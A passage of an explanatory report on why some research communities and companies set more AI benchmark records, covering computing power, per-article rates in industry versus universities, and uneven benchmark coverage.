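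Success could also cause perseverance. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call an improvement to the record a "watershed for many community members". If teams that set a record tend to attract money and stay on the benchmark, while teams that fail move to another, then persevering communities will have more records even if perseverance doesn't help. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how long each community had worked on a benchmark before its first record.

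The finding about technology giants may partly reflect their computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for computer vision suggest that using 30 times as much computing power is associated with a gain 67% to 84% larger. A difference of that size could help explain why some communities keep winning, because the chance of a record depends on the top end of a team's results. If scores follow a bell curve and the record is two standard deviations above a team's average, about 2.3% of its papers will beat it. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, 6.7% will, nearly three times as many. A moderate advantage in resources could therefore produce a large difference in records between teams with equally good ideas.

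### Companies and universities

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study, found a similar pattern in articles from the previous 25 years. All-industry teams were several times more likely than university teams to produce state-of-the-art models, and the industry teams' articles were also more likely to be among the most cited.

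This is a rate per article, so companies' publishing more would not by itself explain it. University teams published most of the research, so they may still set many of the records. If universities published 900 papers and 1% set records, while companies published 100 and 5% did, universities would have nine records and companies five. Anyone who says which group is "leading" has to specify whether they mean the rate or the total.

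A rate per article leaves out unpublished work. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and writes one article about the best will have a much higher rate than a university that writes an article about each of its attempts. Liang and colleagues report that industry's advantage in impact and universities' advantage in novelty remain after controls for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Those controls make it less likely that companies do better only because they hire famous people or work in popular areas. They don't include computing power, which is probably the most important difference between the two groups.

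Liang and colleagues found that papers by university teams were several times more likely to be unconventional than papers by company teams. Collaborations between the two had the most impact overall but were less novel than purely academic work. If new ideas often start in universities and companies then train them at a larger scale, dividing credit by jumps will give most of it to the companies, as in the example of B and D. Liang and colleagues don't trace individual ideas from one group to the other, so their results make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

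These results don't contradict the earlier finding about hybrid communities. Liang and colleagues classify each paper by who wrote it, whereas a community in the 2021 study can connect people who never wrote a paper together. A paper written only by Google employees could therefore count as an industry paper for Liang and colleagues but belong to a hybrid community in the 2021 study.

Universities and companies can now hardly be compared on general-purpose AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used Epoch AI's data to select eight developers that had been at or near the frontier between 2023 and 2026, and all eight are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. Universities' absence from this list is good evidence that they can't afford to train such models, but much weaker evidence about where the methods came from.

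Meta had scores on only nine of the 20 main benchmarks in that analysis, so it had fewer chances to set a record than a company with scores on all 20. A researcher dividing credit among companies should compare them only on benchmarks where they all have scores, or at least count how many benchmarks each company has scores on.
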